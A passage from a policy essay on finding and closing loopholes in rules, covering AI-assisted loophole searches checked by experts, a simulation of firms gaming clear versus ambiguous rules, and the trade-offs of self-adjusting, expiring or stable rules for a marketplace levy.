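Lawyers already look for gaps in this way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) searches the EU's AI Act for strategies companies could use to circumvent it. AI systems can try many more strategies, but someone has to check them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu and colleagues describe the results of their SocioHack experiment as hypotheses that human experts must verify, not as legal advice. The model's own checks caught only 37 per cent of the loopholes that training had uncovered, and the figure varied widely between subjects.

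Expert checking would be affordable for a major rule. If each gap took $2,000 of a lawyer's time, checking all 65 that the model found in the airline rules would cost $130,000. Testing should also continue after drafters make changes, because a change can fail to address the mechanism that creates a gap.

*LegalSim* (2025) suggests building defenses against exploitation into procedures in advance. Its simulated agents look for lawful tactics that impose delay and expense on an opponent. The defenses include adding a little randomness to scheduling, automatically checking for long chains of burdensome steps, and making parties pay more when they impose disproportionate costs on others.

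Testing helps by removing the gaps that are easy to exploit. If avoiders have to build a foreign exchange instead of keeping a running tally, the later stages take longer and fewer users will find the scheme worth joining. Testing probably won't delay avoidance much by making gaps harder to find, since that stage is already so short.

### A simulation of clear rules

Many of these designs depend on clear rules that software can apply. The economist would object that a clear limit also shows companies exactly how far they can go. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, by Xufeng He, tests this with markets of 80 simulated firms. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. Firms repeat strategies that have paid well and sometimes copy profitable rivals.

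The main measure is the share of firms whose conduct lies just inside the legal limit. The table shows averages over the last part of each run, with 30 runs for each kind of rule. Harm and rule changes are measured on the simulation's own scales.

| Rule | Share of firms near the limit | Consumer harm | Share shifting to loopholes | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0 |
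| Clear, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0.114 | 0 |
| Clear, ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.122 | 0.244 |
| Clear, regulator that learns | 0.382 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 3.111 |
| Clear, anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 0.200 |

Ordinary updates barely moved firms away from the limit, but the anti-gaming design lowered the share of firms near it by 0.032 in matched runs, compared with the clear rule that never changed. The design made audits less predictable without increasing their expected number, and it added an outcome check that could trigger a review when there were signs of harm, even if a firm was within the limit. The outcome check had the larger effect on harm, which rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without it but only to 0.179 without the randomness in audits.

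I would not put much weight on the numbers, because the data are synthetic, a single author chose the payoffs, and the model leaves out courts, lobbying and political delay. The benefit near the limit also disappears if "near" means a wider band. Slightly more firms shifted to loopholes, the strategy closest to avoidance, under the anti-gaming design than under the clear rule that never changed. Ambiguous rules did about as well on harm without any updates. But they make it hard for an honest company to tell what the law requires, which the main measures don't capture.

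The outcome check is still useful for choosing review dates. For the levy, the outcome to watch is the share of agents' trade that settles outside the marketplace. The agency could begin a review when this share reaches a set level instead of on a fixed date.

The trigger has to be well below the 1 per cent that counts as material scale. Money market funds doubled about every seven months in the late 1970s. At that pace, a trigger of 0.5 per cent would give about seven months' warning. If a substitute spread 20 times faster, the same trigger would give about 11 days' warning, and a trigger of 0.25 per cent would give about three weeks'. The lower trigger would work only if the agency could measure so small a share reliably.

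### Rules that adjust or expire by themselves

In *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry* (2013), the legal scholar Wulf Kaal proposed adding self-adjusting elements to financial rules. He objected that lawmakers respond to each crisis with "stable" and "presumptively 'optimal' rules", then have to amend them when conditions change. After more than seventy years of relative inactivity, the United States overhauled corporate governance in 2002 and again in 2010.

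Kaal gives three examples of obligations that can change with circumstances. Contingent capital securities are bonds that absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble. Corporate integrity agreements and deferred prosecution agreements are settlements in which a company accepts conditions after suspected misconduct. Each of these binds only particular companies that have agreed to it. A levy that adjusted automatically for everyone would raise harder questions about who had authorized the change.

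People can also manipulate a rule that adjusts automatically. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing system would detect a shortage and raise fares. If the levy fell whenever trade in the marketplace dropped, a few large companies could move their trade out for a day and return at a lower rate. Averaging trade over a longer period would make this more expensive, but the levy would respond more slowly.

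Expiry dates avoid that problem, but they make lawmakers reconsider a rule only if renewal takes some effort. Congress simply kept renewing its 1966 extension of Regulation Q. France's monthly updates worked better. They were due to last six months from February 2023, and the government extended them once, according to LégiFiscal. The Banque de France returned to quarterly publication in 2024, when rates were steadier.

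### The case for leaving a rule alone

Each revision of a rule costs money for people who were already complying. If each revision of the levy costs a company $5,000 in advice and software, and the government makes three a year, the company pays $15,000 a year to adapt. The company trading $20 million would pay this on top of a levy of $200,000. A company trading $500,000 would owe a levy of only $5,000, so adapting would cost it three times as much as the levy.

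Updates can also teach avoiders how the regulator decides. Xufeng He warns that if firms learn this, faster revision "can become part of the game". A model by Zrnic and colleagues partly supports the warning. In it, whichever side changes more slowly in effect moves first, because the faster side adapts to it. A regulator that leaves a rule in place can choose one that will still work after people have adapted. If it changes the rule faster than people can respond, they begin to base their behavior on the change they expect. However, both sides sometimes do better when the regulator is the faster side, so the model is not a general argument for slow regulation.

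The strongest argument against patching a rule is that avoidance sometimes shows the rule was bad. In 1981 Scott called the deposit ceilings a "savings account cartel". He observed that banks and thrifts both wanted the government to hamper money market funds because the funds paid market rates to small savers, which was supposedly the aim of the law ending the ceilings. If regulators had closed money market funds within 23 days, the ceilings would have scored better on effective share, but savers would have been worse off.

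People will try to avoid almost any levy, good or bad, so avoidance alone is not a reason for repeal. Who avoids the levy and who still pays it matters more. Money market funds gave small savers a way around Regulation Q. The levy is meant to help people with weak agents or none. If large companies move their trade elsewhere and households keep paying, the government should quickly close the loophole or repeal the levy, because it would then be taking money mainly from people it was supposed to help.
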